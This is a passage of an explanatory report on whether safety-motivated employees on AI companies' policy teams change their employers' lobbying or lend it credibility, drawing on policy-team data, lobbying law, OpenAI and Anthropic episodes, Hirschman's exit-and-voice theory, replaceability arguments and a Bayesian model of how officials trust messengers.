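# Do safety-motivated staff on AI company policy teams advance safety or lend their employers cover?

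## What do policy teams at AI companies do, and what is the dispute about?

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ policy teams to study proposed rules, advise management on what position to take and prepare the company's case to governments. Most policy staff are not registered lobbyists. Some took the job mainly to reduce serious harm from AI, and people who worry about AI disagree sharply over whether these safety-motivated staff help. Some think they move their employers towards accepting stronger rules, while others think their good reputation makes the companies' self-interested lobbying easier to believe.

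### The work, from tracking a bill to lobbying on it

*Investing in Political Expertise* (Hall and Sun, 2026) is the first attempt to measure corporate policy teams across the US economy, and it also describes what they do. The description draws mainly on Hall and Sun's own time in corporate America, supported by job postings and a consultancy report, so it is informed but rough. It fits well with what AI companies have disclosed about their own teams.

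Policy staff start by monitoring bills and regulations at every level of government and trying to anticipate the next ones. AI companies in the United States now have to follow many state legislatures at once. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had hired one person to run policy across the Northeast, another for the Southeast and a third for state cyber defence policy, according to Axios' *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's policy work, wants large states to pass similar laws that together form a national standard while Congress fails to pass one.

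The team then advises management on whether to engage at all, which measures to support or oppose, and how to present the company's interest. The duties in one Netflix job posting in Hall and Sun's data include explaining to the business what policy developments would mean for it. Policy staff can also advise on products, and may warn against a design that would provoke a political backlash.

Once management settles on a position, policy staff write it up. In June, OpenAI (2026) published a public policy agenda that opens with the company's mission and five principles. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Anthropic's Public Policy team drafts the suggestions the company sends to lawmakers. Policy teams also commission polls and studies to support their company's position.

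Staff take this material to officials and possible allies, such as think tanks and nonprofits. A briefing doesn't have to be about a particular bill. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and then its head of policy, said in Axios' *Inside Anthropic's D.C. blitz* (2025) that the company was expanding in Washington to prepare lawmakers for how AI would reshape American industries.

Lobbyists argue for the company's position in meetings with legislators and their staff, using research and wording from the policy team. Hall and Sun found that a firm that adds one lobbyist also tends to add about 0.6 policy workers, after accounting for trends that affect all firms in a given year.

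### Who does it, and who decides

Policy researchers study what a rule would do and often publish the results. Miles Brundage did this work at OpenAI until he left in October 2024. Government affairs staff maintain relationships with officials and present the company's views to them. Some may also be registered lobbyists, which means their contacts with federal officials have crossed a legal threshold.

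In March 2026, Anthropic separated its research on AI's effects from its policy advocacy. It moved the research into a new Anthropic Institute under Clark and put Sarah Heck, formerly of the White House National Security Council, in charge of Public Policy. Anthropic describes Heck's team as working on areas where the company already has "defined priorities and perspectives", including model transparency and export controls. Clark told The Information that the company was also bringing in a government relations person, who would report to Heck and be its main contact in Washington. Research and advocacy remain connected, since Anthropic expects the Institute's findings to inform how the whole company acts.

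Executives normally have the final word on a position. Hall and Sun describe policy teams as advising management, and the reporting lines at AI companies are consistent with this. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence* (2026) reports that Heck answers to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. At OpenAI, Lehane is chief global affairs officer. The journalist Lapowsky, in *The “guerilla warrior” who taught OpenAI to fight*, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying the company relies on technical input in forming its policy positions. Staff who give input can still be overruled. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models, while some of its longtime employees publicly supported it.

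### How large policy teams are

Hall and Sun used public LinkedIn profiles of roughly 100 million workers, collected by the data company Revelio Labs. They first searched job titles for terms such as "policy", "government" and "regulatory affair". This search was too broad, returning over 1.5 million positions, including people who merely manage government contracts. Hall and Sun then used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge whether each of more than 40,000 job postings with matching titles was a policy job, based on its duties. On 500 postings that they also coded by hand, its answers matched theirs 95.8% of the time. They then trained a statistical model on GPT-4's answers to estimate the probability that each LinkedIn position was a policy job, based on the title, industry, firm size and year. They added up these probabilities to get the headcount.

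Hall and Sun counted 258,722 policy workers in the United States, or 167,417 without those in regulatory compliance. The same firms hired 12,923 lobbyists. The average Fortune 100 company had about 52 policy staff and 18 lobbyists. Under 2% of policy staff had previously worked in state or national government, compared with nearly 70% of lobbyists. An appendix table gives the shares as 4.2% and 49%, which is still a wide gap. They infer that companies want lobbyists for their connections and policy staff for their expertise.

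They say they have no direct quantitative evidence of what policy staff do each day or how much time they spend on it, so the ratio of headcounts doesn't measure relative effort. They also say the count may be too low if policy staff are unusually likely to stay off LinkedIn.

The count may also be too high. Hall and Sun had a second language model, Google's Gemini, sort the policy postings by main function. It classified 42% as compliance and another 20% as not describing a policy role. About 16% centred on advocacy to policymakers and 15% on research. If the same shares held among workers, about 97,500 people would remain in policy work proper, still more than seven times the number of lobbyists. The broad result holds after that correction, but the 13-to-1 ratio in the paper's abstract is too uncertain to rely on heavily.

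It is less clear how well the portrait fits AI companies. The Fortune 100 averages cover Meta and Amazon but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and the people who run policy at the latter two companies often have the government background that Hall and Sun associate with lobbyists. Examples include Heck and Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, who was chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Recruits Ex-Newsom, Clinton Adviser for Global Policy Job* (2026). Even in the wider data, about a quarter of in-house lobbyists also count as policy workers.

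### Why lobbying disclosures miss most of it

Federal law requires a company to name an employee as a lobbyist only if that person makes more than one lobbying contact with a covered official, such as a member of Congress or a congressional aide, and spends at least 20% of their time for the company on lobbying activities over a three-month period. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of a lawyer who spends a quarter of his time for a client on lobbying activities but is not a lobbyist because he contacts no official. Research and planning count as lobbying activities when the person doing them intends them for use in contacts. A registered company must include their cost in the total it reports, but it does not have to name the employees who did the work unless they meet both conditions.

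The Act also does not cover lobbying of state governments, so OpenAI's regional hires do not have to appear in federal filings for their state work. States keep their own lobbying registers.

The filings do show a sharp rise in interest. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reports that the advocacy group Public Citizen counted 1,672 lobbyists working on AI issues at the end of 2022 and 6,110 in 2025. In Public Citizen's ranking for 2025, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce comes first with 91 AI lobbyists, ahead of Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Intuit, which sells tax software, had 51, so the count covers business in general, not only firms that develop AI. The filings don't record who inside a company argued for its position or who argued against it and lost, which is the information needed to resolve the dispute.

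### The two claims

Those who think safety-motivated staff do good in these jobs point to their access to management and officials. AI companies will try to shape legislation whoever works for them, and officials will listen because the companies know things about their systems that nobody else does. An employee who understands the dangers can press management to accept a rule it would otherwise fight, and can tell officials accurately what the technology does. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours treats AI catastrophe as one of the world's most pressing problems. Its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) includes some governance research and advocacy roles among the jobs that may reduce the risk, even at a company that makes the world more dangerous overall. The guide also credits company governance staff with contributing to policies such as the US executive order on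 safe AI, but does not trace anyone's part in the order.

The opposing case is that frontier models cost so much to train that only backers who expect a profit will pay for them, and a company that depends on such backers will not keep funding a department whose proposals hurt the business. On this view, management lets policy staff work on whatever is harmless or useful to it and overrules them on the rest. Many of these staff come from nonprofits and research groups that officials trust, and they still have friends there, so a proposal that serves the company meets less suspicion than it would from a bank or an oil firm. This report calls that effect cover, meaning the credibility a company's position gains from the reputation of staff who did not shape it or would not have chosen it. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. 80,000 Hours concedes part of the point in a footnote,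 which warns that companies have a conflict of interest when they shape the policy that will govern them and their competitors.

The same person can both advance safety and lend her employer cover. Suppose an employee persuades her company to accept mandatory safety reporting in a bill but fails to persuade it to accept penalties. The company lobbies against the penalties, and a legislator who respects her takes its objections more seriously because she works there. She has strengthened one part of the bill and helped to weaken another, and whether her presence improved the bill overall depends on which effect is larger.

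Former officials' recollections of Anna Makanju, who led OpenAI's policy work until August 2024, show how hard it is for outsiders to separate advancing safety from providing cover. One former Biden administration official told Lapowsky that she "genuinely cared about AI safety". A former Obama administration official said that she was trying to get OpenAI an audience and have people see it as a constructive player. Both may well be right. Whether the trust she earned also gave OpenAI cover depends on how much she shaped the positions she presented, and the officials she dealt with were poorly placed to know that.

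Whether a person in one of these jobs advances safety or lends the company cover depends on what would have happened without them. Counterfactual influence is the difference between what the company does with a given person in the job and what it would do with the likely replacement. An employee who wins an argument that any successor would also have won has no counterfactual influence, however good the outcome. Similarly, an employee lends cover to the extent that officials believe the company more than they would have if somebody else had delivered the same message.

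Much therefore depends on who would replace the safety-motivated employee, which people on both sides tend to leave vague. If a conventional corporate lobbyist would take the job, she may both have a lot of influence and lend a lot of cover, because the lobbyist would bring neither her views nor her reputation. Both effects would be close to zero if her replacement were an equally worried colleague. Defenders are inconsistent if they call her irreplaceable when counting her influence but easily replaced when counting the credibility she lends, and critics are inconsistent if they do the reverse. The two effects differ only when an employee's views and reputation don't match. For example, a junior employee who fears the technology but is unknown to officials might have some influence while lending little cover.

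80,000 Hours is sceptical of relying on replaceability at all. It argues that a job offer is some reason to think the candidate would do the work better than the next person in line, and that beyond this the effect is usually too hard to model. That seems right as advice to an applicant. It gives reason to expect a policy employee to make some difference, but that difference could be good or bad.

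Nobody can observe how the same company would have acted with someone else in the job, so all the evidence is indirect. The closest thing to a test is a company's conduct on particular bills: what it asked legislators to change, whether its position later changed, and whether the staff who might have changed it were there at the time. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI asks people to judge its policy views by what it says and does publicly. But it can be unclear what counts as the company's conduct. OpenAI says its president's support for Leading the Future, a political committee that spends on elections to resist state AI laws, is personal, while Lapowsky reports that Lehane had input into the group's creation.

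Public conduct also doesn't reveal the reasons behind it. People who resigned have given some of those reasons, but they are more likely than those who stayed to have lost internal arguments. Shareholdings and exit contracts show what an employee stood to lose by speaking freely, but not whether anyone kept quiet. Researchers have studied ethics and responsibility staff at technology companies more closely than they have studied AI policy teams, and there are now records of what happened to internal reformers in the tobacco, oil and social media industries. Those industries sold different products, though, which may limit the comparison with AI companies.

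## How could safety-minded staff change what a company asks of governments?

Executives decide what an AI company asks of governments. An employee who wants a different position can change what executives know by writing the first draft or supplying technical facts. She can also make the position they prefer harder to maintain, by allying with colleagues the company needs to keep or by warning of damage to its reputation. If she briefs officials, she may affect the law without changing the company's position.

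### Writing the draft and supplying the facts

Whoever writes the first draft of a company's position influences who has to argue for changes. An employee who wants mandatory testing of new models can include it in the draft, so that colleagues who dislike testing have to make the case for cutting it. Otherwise, the employee has to make the case for adding it, usually with less time. A draft can also be kept ready until management wants one. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that since August Chris Lehane's team at OpenAI had been stockpiling policy proposals, some new and some repackaged, to release after the November midterm elections. The proposals include mandatory safeguards for the most powerful systems, which Lehane calls "speed limits".

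A safety-motivated writer on that team could have greatly influenced how strict the safeguards were. But VandeHei and Allen credit the proposals to Lehane and his team as a whole, and Lehane attributes the company's urgency to how fast AI capabilities are advancing. If he is right, OpenAI might have made much the same proposals whoever wrote the draft.

To influence the company's position this way, an employee must be the person assigned to write the draft. She also needs a senior colleague who will defend it in meetings she doesn't attend. She will fail if management settled the position before asking for a draft, or if lawyers and product managers cut the important clauses in review.

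Technical facts help when management opposes a rule because it has misjudged what the rule would involve. Suppose a bill requires certain tests before a company releases a model, and executives expect this to delay every release by three months. An employee who knows the testing schedule might show them that the company already runs most of the tests and that the real delay would be a week. She needs enough technical understanding to be right, access to the testing teams, and the executives' trust. She can't do much if they object for some other reason, such as fear of lawsuits. An honest employee who discovers that a rule would be more burdensome than management thought also has to report that, which will probably harden the company's opposition.

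### Allies the company cannot easily replace

A company can probably replace a policy analyst more easily than a leading machine learning researcher, so policy staff may do better by persuading researchers than by arguing alone. In October 2026, Curi reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that elite researchers were leading a revolt over strategy at their companies. According to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of the Axios reporting, such researchers have great leverage because they are scarce, and some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. According to the summary, they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states.

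A source close to the Trump administration complained that the researchers had "castrated" OpenAI and that it no longer counted as a leader on policy. The complaint is some evidence that the researchers had influence. It also suggests that officials who find a company's positions inconsistent may give them less weight, including the positions its safety-motivated staff fought for.

Policy staff can tell these researchers what the company is asking of governments. Someone who trains models may not know that her employer supports a bill in Illinois, or what is wrong with it. An alliance therefore needs friendships across departments and enough openness for policy staff to discuss the company's positions with colleagues.

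The Illinois case shows how hard it is to tell whether such pressure worked. OpenAI supported a state bill, SB 3444, that would have limited AI companies' liability for catastrophes. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reports that employees expressed disappointment, and that within weeks OpenAI had dropped the bill and endorsed a much stronger one, SB 315. Staff may have changed the company's position. However, Fortune (2026) had already reported in April that experts thought SB 3444 was unlikely to pass, because it was so weak and Illinois had been a leader in regulating AI. OpenAI therefore had reason to abandon the bill even if no employees had complained.

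Management can also make dissent look risky. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who had written to its board and safety committees asking it to halt work on models that would be harder to monitor. OpenAI denied that their safety concerns played any part in the decision, according to reporter.gr's *H OpenAI αρνείται ότι απέλυσε ερευνητές που προειδοποιούσαν για τους κινδύνους*, which relays a CNBC report. 72news.ru attributes three dismissals at the company to mishandling of confidential information. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, the dismissals may have made colleagues more careful about what they share and with whom, and an alliance between policy staff and researchers depends on sharing information.

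### Warning of damage to the company's reputation

Executives who don't share an employee's fears about AI may still care what customers, recruits and legislators think of them. The clearest example is the objection by OpenAI staff to Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes state AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave it $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. An employee told Transformer that staff pressed Lehane at a tense meeting in May 2026 to clarify the company's relationship with the group. *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes what followed, using internal Slack messages. According to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), an Arabic summary of the leaked messages, staff warned that Brockman's support was hurting OpenAI's reputation and could drive talented people to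 Anthropic.

Marketplace's *AI spending takes center stage ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that Brockman withdrew from the second donation, saying that the group had become a "distraction" at OpenAI. Because he gave this reason himself, his withdrawal is better evidence of staff influence than the Illinois switch, where we know only the order of events. The staff also had a specific warning to give, that colleagues would leave for Anthropic. Executives can estimate that loss, so the warning is harder to ignore than a general one that people will think badly of the company.

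But the staff's success was limited. The committee kept the first $25 million, and in late October Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reported that the committee was spending millions to influence at least 48 congressional races. The donation was also Brockman's personal money, so withdrawing it did not change what OpenAI asked of legislators.

The statement OpenAI published on 1 June, after the staff complaints, committed the company to even less. OpenAI said that it had never donated to a super PAC and would be open about any future donation. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* credits employees with winning "meaningful clarifications and commitments". "Clarifications" seems fair, but the commitments in the June statement concern openness about political activity and do not bind OpenAI to a position on any bill. The clarifications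 were also incomplete. Transformer points out that the statement left out Lehane's part in setting up the group, and reports that the head of an affiliated nonprofit had described OpenAI as one of its funders a month earlier. OpenAI and Leading the Future both deny that OpenAI gave any money.

The usual weakness of warning managers about the company's reputation is that they can respond by changing only what outsiders would see and object to, which may be much less than the employee wanted changed.

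### Giving officials accurate information

An employee who fails to persuade management may still help officials understand the technology. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, says governments are so short of AI expertise that they often don't know what questions to ask (Chalfant 2026, in *Debatable*). He says companies know things that governments don't, including which dangerous abilities are emerging in new models and how well safety tests work. An official with accurate information about these things can write effective rules and recognize bad objections, which gives the company less reason to raise them.

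Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, agrees in the same article that government should collect as much information from companies as it can, but he objects to letting them write the rules. Companies often provide information and try to influence the rules in the same meeting. The employee who explains how a safety test works is usually there to present her company's view of the bill that would require it.

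A safety-minded employee needs permission to meet officials, enough technical knowledge to answer their questions, and their trust. That trust can also help the company promote positions she dislikes. Confidentiality limits what she can tell officials, and management can send someone else or agree with her on a script that is true but leaves out the most useful facts. Those may be the facts the company least wants officials to hear.

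### Exit and voice

Most of these routes work better if the employee might leave. The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of why in *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* (1970), which distinguishes two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. People can leave it, which he calls exit, or complain and try to change it, which he calls voice.

Hirschman developed the idea to explain why the Nigerian railways performed badly for years without provoking much demand for reform. Lowenstein (2025) recounts his explanation that the angriest freight customers could easily switch to private lorries, and once they did, they stopped complaining to the railways. Psych Safety's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* summarises the argument as a general pattern in which the people who care most about quality, and would complain most effectively, tend to leave first.

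Managers can ignore a complaint from someone who has no alternative, so staff who want to change a company from within still need to be able to leave. OpenAI employees used this leverage in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. 80,000 Hours recounts that employees threatened to leave, that Altman regained control and that most of the board changed. The threat was credible because Altman appeared willing to take the staff to Microsoft. This kind of leverage doesn't inherently favour safety, because staff who threaten to leave together get more of whatever they want, which in this case was Altman's return.

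Departures can also strengthen later complaints inside a company. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to found Anthropic, partly over disagreements about safety. On Hirschman's account, OpenAI lost some of its strongest internal critics when they left. But their departure also created a rival where worried researchers could find work, and five years later, OpenAI staff who objected to Brockman's donations cited the risk of losing people to Anthropic.

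Loyalty, in Hirschman's sense, is an attachment that keeps people in an organisation when they could do better elsewhere. It delays exit and so gives voice time to work. *Listen Closely*, Adelman's essay on Hirschman's book, opens with James Mattis, who stayed for two years as President Trump's defence secretary despite profound disagreements before resigning. Loyalty stops helping once managers are certain an employee will never leave, because the risk of losing her was what made them listen.

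Hirschman was mostly thinking about customers and members, and he assumed that they usually lose nothing by exit, while voice takes time and effort. Employees, however, can lose a great deal by leaving. Hirschman later argued that people had underrated voice in some situations, including those where the effort of speaking up becomes a benefit. This seems to describe many safety-motivated staff, since someone who took the job to argue for caution loses less by arguing than a colleague who wants a quiet career.

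Managers often prefer critics to leave. *Exit strategies*, in strategy+business, explains Hirschman's point that competing firms may then trade malcontents without improving. If worried staff move between AI companies in this way, each company could hire many of them without any company changing its lobbying.

One policy employee's threat to resign probably won't worry an AI company much unless she would be hard to replace or valuable colleagues would leave with her.

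### The replaceability argument

Philosophers developed the replaceability argument in debates about whether to take a lucrative job and give the money away. In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) defended doing so even when the career is morally controversial. He argues that if a would-be donor turns down a bank job, somebody else will take it, do roughly the same harm and probably give less to charity, so the donor makes a difference mainly through the donations. He also considers the objections that taking part in harm is wrong and that it compromises a person's integrity.

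People can use the argument to excuse AI policy work, because the company would lobby anyway, or to discount it, because a successor would have won the same internal arguments. A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's ethics blog warns of a bias that affects both uses, which is that people feel wholly responsible for the good they do but less responsible for harm, because they share that responsibility with everyone else involved. A policy employee may remember the clause she saved as her own achievement but regard the rest of the lobbying campaign as the company's.

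Comparing two candidates for one job is also too simple. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, calls this comparison the Simple Analysis and argues that it ignores a chain of further replacements, the Iteration Effect. The candidate who loses the AI policy job takes another one, perhaps at a think tank, and displaces a third person, who goes somewhere else. The candidate who is hired also leaves a vacancy at her old job, which someone else must fill. Her full effect is the sum of the changes along both chains, and nobody can trace them very far.

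80,000 Hours helped to popularise the replaceability argument and later backed away from it. *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) says that concluding from replaceability that a job has little impact requires a much more detailed analysis, like the one 80,000 Hours had done for doctors. It also suggests asking an employer what it would do if it couldn't hire you. 80,000 Hours has since added that AI companies' high salaries and fast hiring point to a shortage of talent, in which case an extra recruit may add to the total work done without displacing anybody.

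An invented example shows what the argument can do. Suppose a company will back a safety bill with probability 0.30 if a particular staffer has the job, and with probability 0.22 if her likely replacement has it. Suppose also that the company's backing raises the bill's chance of passing by 10 percentage points. The staffer's contribution is then

(0.30 − 0.22) × 10 = 0.8 percentage points.

She adds 0.8 points, because 2.2 of the 3 points (0.30 × 10) would have come without her. That may still be a good result for one person's year of work on an important law.

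If the next candidate is equally worried about AI and equally persuasive, both probabilities are 0.30 and the staffer adds nothing by taking the job. Any benefit would then have to come from Todd's chain, for instance if the other candidate does useful work in government instead.

Suppose the staffer can't affect whether the company backs the bill and can only soften the wording of its opposition. The probability of backing is 0.22 with or without her, so the company opposes the bill with probability 0.78. If a harsh letter cuts the bill's chance of passing by 5 points and a mild one by 4.5, she raises that chance by 0.78 × 0.5, or about 0.4 points. But a mild letter may well sound more reasonable and persuade more legislators. If it cuts the bill's chance by 6 points, she lowers that chance by about 0.8 points, which would cancel the entire gain in the original example. The calculation also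 treats the bill as fixed. If the company will only back a version without penalties, she has raised the chance of a weaker law.

To distinguish 0.30 from 0.22 by the usual statistical standards, a researcher would have to watch the company respond to about 470 comparable bills with the staffer in the job and another 470 with her replacement. People who feel sure that their presence does or doesn't make a difference of this size are relying on judgement.

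### The case for joining, and whether employers pick people who agree

80,000 Hours argues that working inside a company also helps employees write better safety policies, because they have more contact with the people and systems those policies cover. It adds that good practice can spread between companies. In 2023, Anthropic published a responsible scaling policy that committed it to stronger precautions as its models became more dangerous. This seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. A safety-minded employee can also become part of a company's "conscience", although 80,000 Hours concedes that raising objections often won't make a difference and could backfire.

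80,000 Hours' newer advice is more urgent, saying that people at these companies have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI: the employees who complained about political activity; Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute; and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. Leung and Kokotajlo did the work it praises after leaving OpenAI, so they are better evidence that the job is useful training than that it gives people influence over the company.

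80,000 Hours has a conflict of interest, which it discloses: a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president. Even so, its guide says that wanting to influence a company's decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason for joining, and should count as a bonus for people who expect to do good in other ways. That advice is easy for an alignment researcher to follow but awkward for a policy employee, because influencing the company's decisions is a large part of the policy job.

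Critics doubt that she would want to change much, because employers can hire people who already agree with them. 80,000 Hours itself warns applicants that most staff speak honestly but "are selected for their belief in the company's decisions". It has also heard of companies encouraging people who applied for risk-reducing jobs to try for other roles. After hiring, those who disagree most are the most likely to leave, and those who stay may come to think like their colleagues. If companies hired and kept only people who agreed with them, the two probabilities in the example would be equal. The company might still take good positions, but it would do so because its executives wanted to.

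In 2026, OpenAI employees openly disagreed with management about political spending and about the Illinois bill, so selection is not complete, at least there. However, the two employees Transformer quotes by name, Jason Wolfe and Shantanu Jain, are technical researchers. This is roughly what one would expect, because a company hires researchers for a scarce skill and has to tolerate a wider range of opinions among them, while it can reasonably ask the people who will represent it to governments whether they support its positions. The objection is therefore stronger against policy staff than against researchers. A candidate for a policy job can test the objection by asking, before accepting, when someone on the team last changed the company's position on a bill.

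## How could their presence lend cover to lobbying they would not choose?

An employee who never changes her company's position on a bill can still affect how other people respond to that position. Officials may believe the company's argument because she is the one making it. Researchers who share her worries may assume she has checked what the company is asking for and not check it themselves. She may come to agree with the company, or stop objecting. She is also not working at the nonprofit or government office she might otherwise have joined.

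In a July 2024 opinion essay, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, Hermle argues that policy work at a for-profit AI company is corporate lobbying and deserves the same suspicion. In other industries, advocates tend to see a move from a nonprofit to a corporate lobbying team as greenwashing at best and betrayal at worst. Hermle thinks AI companies escape this suspicion because their policy teams stay close to safety groups. Hermle reasons from commercial incentives and gives no evidence of how officials react, so the conclusion about them is a hypothesis.

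### Why officials believe one messenger more than another

When a company tells a legislator that a provision in a bill is unworkable, he often can't check the claim himself, so he has to decide whether to trust the person making it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules meant to restrain it, partly because companies know so much more than regulators do.

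Say he starts with no view and gives the claim a probability of 0.5. How far he should move depends on how much likelier the messenger is to make the claim when it is true than when it is false. An ordinary lobbyist might make it 90% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, then gives

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.85 ≈ 0.53.

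The lobbyist has told him almost nothing, because lobbyists nearly always say this. Now suppose the messenger is a policy employee with a reputation for caring about AI safety. The legislator thinks that she too would make the claim 90% of the time if it were true, but only 30% of the time if it were false. The same rule gives

(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75.

If the legislator has judged the safety-motivated staffer correctly, his trust in her is justified. Out of 100 provisions, half of them unworkable, she would call 60 unworkable and be right about 45 of those, or 75%. But suppose she follows her employer's instructions and, like the lobbyist, calls 80% of the workable provisions unworkable. She would then call 85 provisions unworkable and still be right about only 45, or 53%. The legislator would still think her claims had a 75% chance of being true, and the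 extra 22 percentage points are the cover she gives her employer.

The two cases differ in whether she can and does refuse when the company wants her to say something false. Her expertise doesn't help the legislator if she would deliver the message regardless.

He may not know which kind of employee he is dealing with. If he thinks that half of safety-motivated staff would refuse and half would follow instructions, he should expect a false claim from one of them 55% of the time, and his belief rises to 0.62. That is less trust than the honest employee deserves and more than the obedient one does. Honest staff can therefore lend cover to colleagues they have never met by improving the average reputation of people who do these jobs.

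### What research on lobbying adds

Economists often study lobbying as a way of giving officials information. Officials know that each interest group is biased, so they compare what competing groups tell them. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) showed how this comparison can mislead them when two apparently separate groups are financially linked. The study matched comments on US federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with donations from companies' charitable foundations to nonprofits.

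According to Chicago Booth's account of the study by Bertrand and colleagues, a recent donation from a company made a nonprofit 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as the company, after allowing for the chance that the two simply had similar interests. The nonprofit's comments also tended to resemble the company's. Bertrand and colleagues found that when a company's recent grantees commented on a rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comments.

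Marquis, discussing the study in Stanford Social Innovation Review, said regulators probably think such nonprofits are independent. He gave the example of the American campaigns in the 2010s to tax sugary drinks, which failed after nonprofits that had received money from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo spoke against them.

This is probably the closest thing to a measurement of cover, but it concerns nonprofits, not employees. Similar wording in a final rule also doesn't prove that the agency was misled. More importantly, an official who meets a company's policy employee knows who pays her and can allow for it, whereas he can't allow for a grant he has never heard of. But he can't tell how free she is to disagree with her employer.

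Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied AI policy more directly in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), through 17 interviews with experts in government, universities and civil society. In nine interviews, experts said companies gain influence by managing information, and in seven they cited status, meaning the deference industry figures receive because of their standing. More experts worried that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none than to rules designed to shut out competitors. But most did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, and Wei and colleagues contacted nobody who then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviews make it plausible that status matters, but they do not show how much.

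### Ethics washing

Critics accused technology companies of something similar, which they call ethics washing by analogy with greenwashing, before safety-motivated policy staff attracted much attention. *How Can We Know if You are Serious?* (Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade, 2025) defines ethics washing as signalling a commitment to ethics without acting in ways that sufficiently match the signal.

*Ethics as an escape from regulation* (Wagner, 2018) argues that companies and governments had come to treat ethics as an easy alternative to law. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly stressed how ethically the company behaved. She blamed the British government for a scandal in which DeepMind had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. Wagner doesn't accuse her of insincerity, and he says many people who work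 on technology ethics think hard about it. But an audience that trusted her might have been less inclined to hold the company responsible.

According to an article in Quartz, technology companies can claim to have AI ethics under control by employing high-status specialists, and so deflect questions from activists and policymakers. Yew and Judge (2025) extend the argument to safety research in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, which examines how companies use privacy tools, model evaluations and alignment techniques (methods of making AI systems behave as intended) to influence the law.

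Cover is a broader idea than ethics washing, which usually supports the claim that a company is responsible enough to need little regulation. An employee with a good reputation can also lend credibility to a much narrower claim, such as that one reporting deadline is too short, while her company publicly says it wants to be regulated.

Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, warns against dismissing all ethics work as a façade for bad behaviour. She thinks moral philosophy can help people judge competing policies, including ones a company dislikes. Her warning also applies to policy teams. A company that benefits from an employee's good reputation may also have given that person real influence, and critics need evidence about how the employee used it.

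### When colleagues stop checking

Leading researchers can use their leverage only against lobbying they notice. A researcher who believes the policy team shares her fears may reasonably conclude that it has already checked the company's lobbying for problems. If most of her colleagues reason the same way, hardly anyone outside the team is checking it.

Neel Nanda, who worked at Anthropic for six months before leaving in 2022, gave his opinion of the company in an online thread, *Neel Nanda's Shortform*. A commenter replied that technical staff might feel disappointed by what they heard about the company's policy work, then tell themselves that "policy is complicated" and that they were not experts. The commenter thought this attitude was sensible for an individual researcher but bad for accountability. People who worried about Anthropic had once expected its researchers to resign or blow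 the whistle if the company behaved badly, but researchers who defer to the policy team may never learn of the bad behavior.

Another commenter claimed that people at the best AI policy organisations considered Anthropic's policy work "mostly anti-helpful", and that employees kept deferring to the policy team anyway. These are forum opinions supported by little beyond hearsay, including rumours that Anthropic had acted against SB 1047. Nanda was more favourable, saying he would generally bet on Anthropic to push for more of the policies he supported than any other AI company would, though perhaps not as hard as he wanted.

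But his answer also illustrates the worry. He had been surprised and somewhat sad to hear Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, say publicly that it was too early to regulate, if he had understood them correctly. He put little weight on his reaction because policy was not his field. Someone at a company with a team of conventional lobbyists might have trusted that reaction more readily.

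OpenAI's employees did not defer in 2026, when they challenged management over political spending and the Illinois liability bill. But large donations to a political committee are easy to notice and form an opinion about. A request to change "shall" to "may" in one clause of a bill could matter as much, and few researchers would see it. The first commenter proposed that technical staff ask Clark and Amodei to explain their positions. A policy team could make this easier by circulating every letter it sends to legislators.

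### Agreeing with the employer, or keeping quiet

A policy employee works with lawyers, product managers and engineers who know how a bill would inconvenience them. She usually likes these colleagues and hears their objections in detail, but she hears the case for the bill less often than she did at her old job. After a year or two, she may sincerely believe that a provision she used to support is unworkable.

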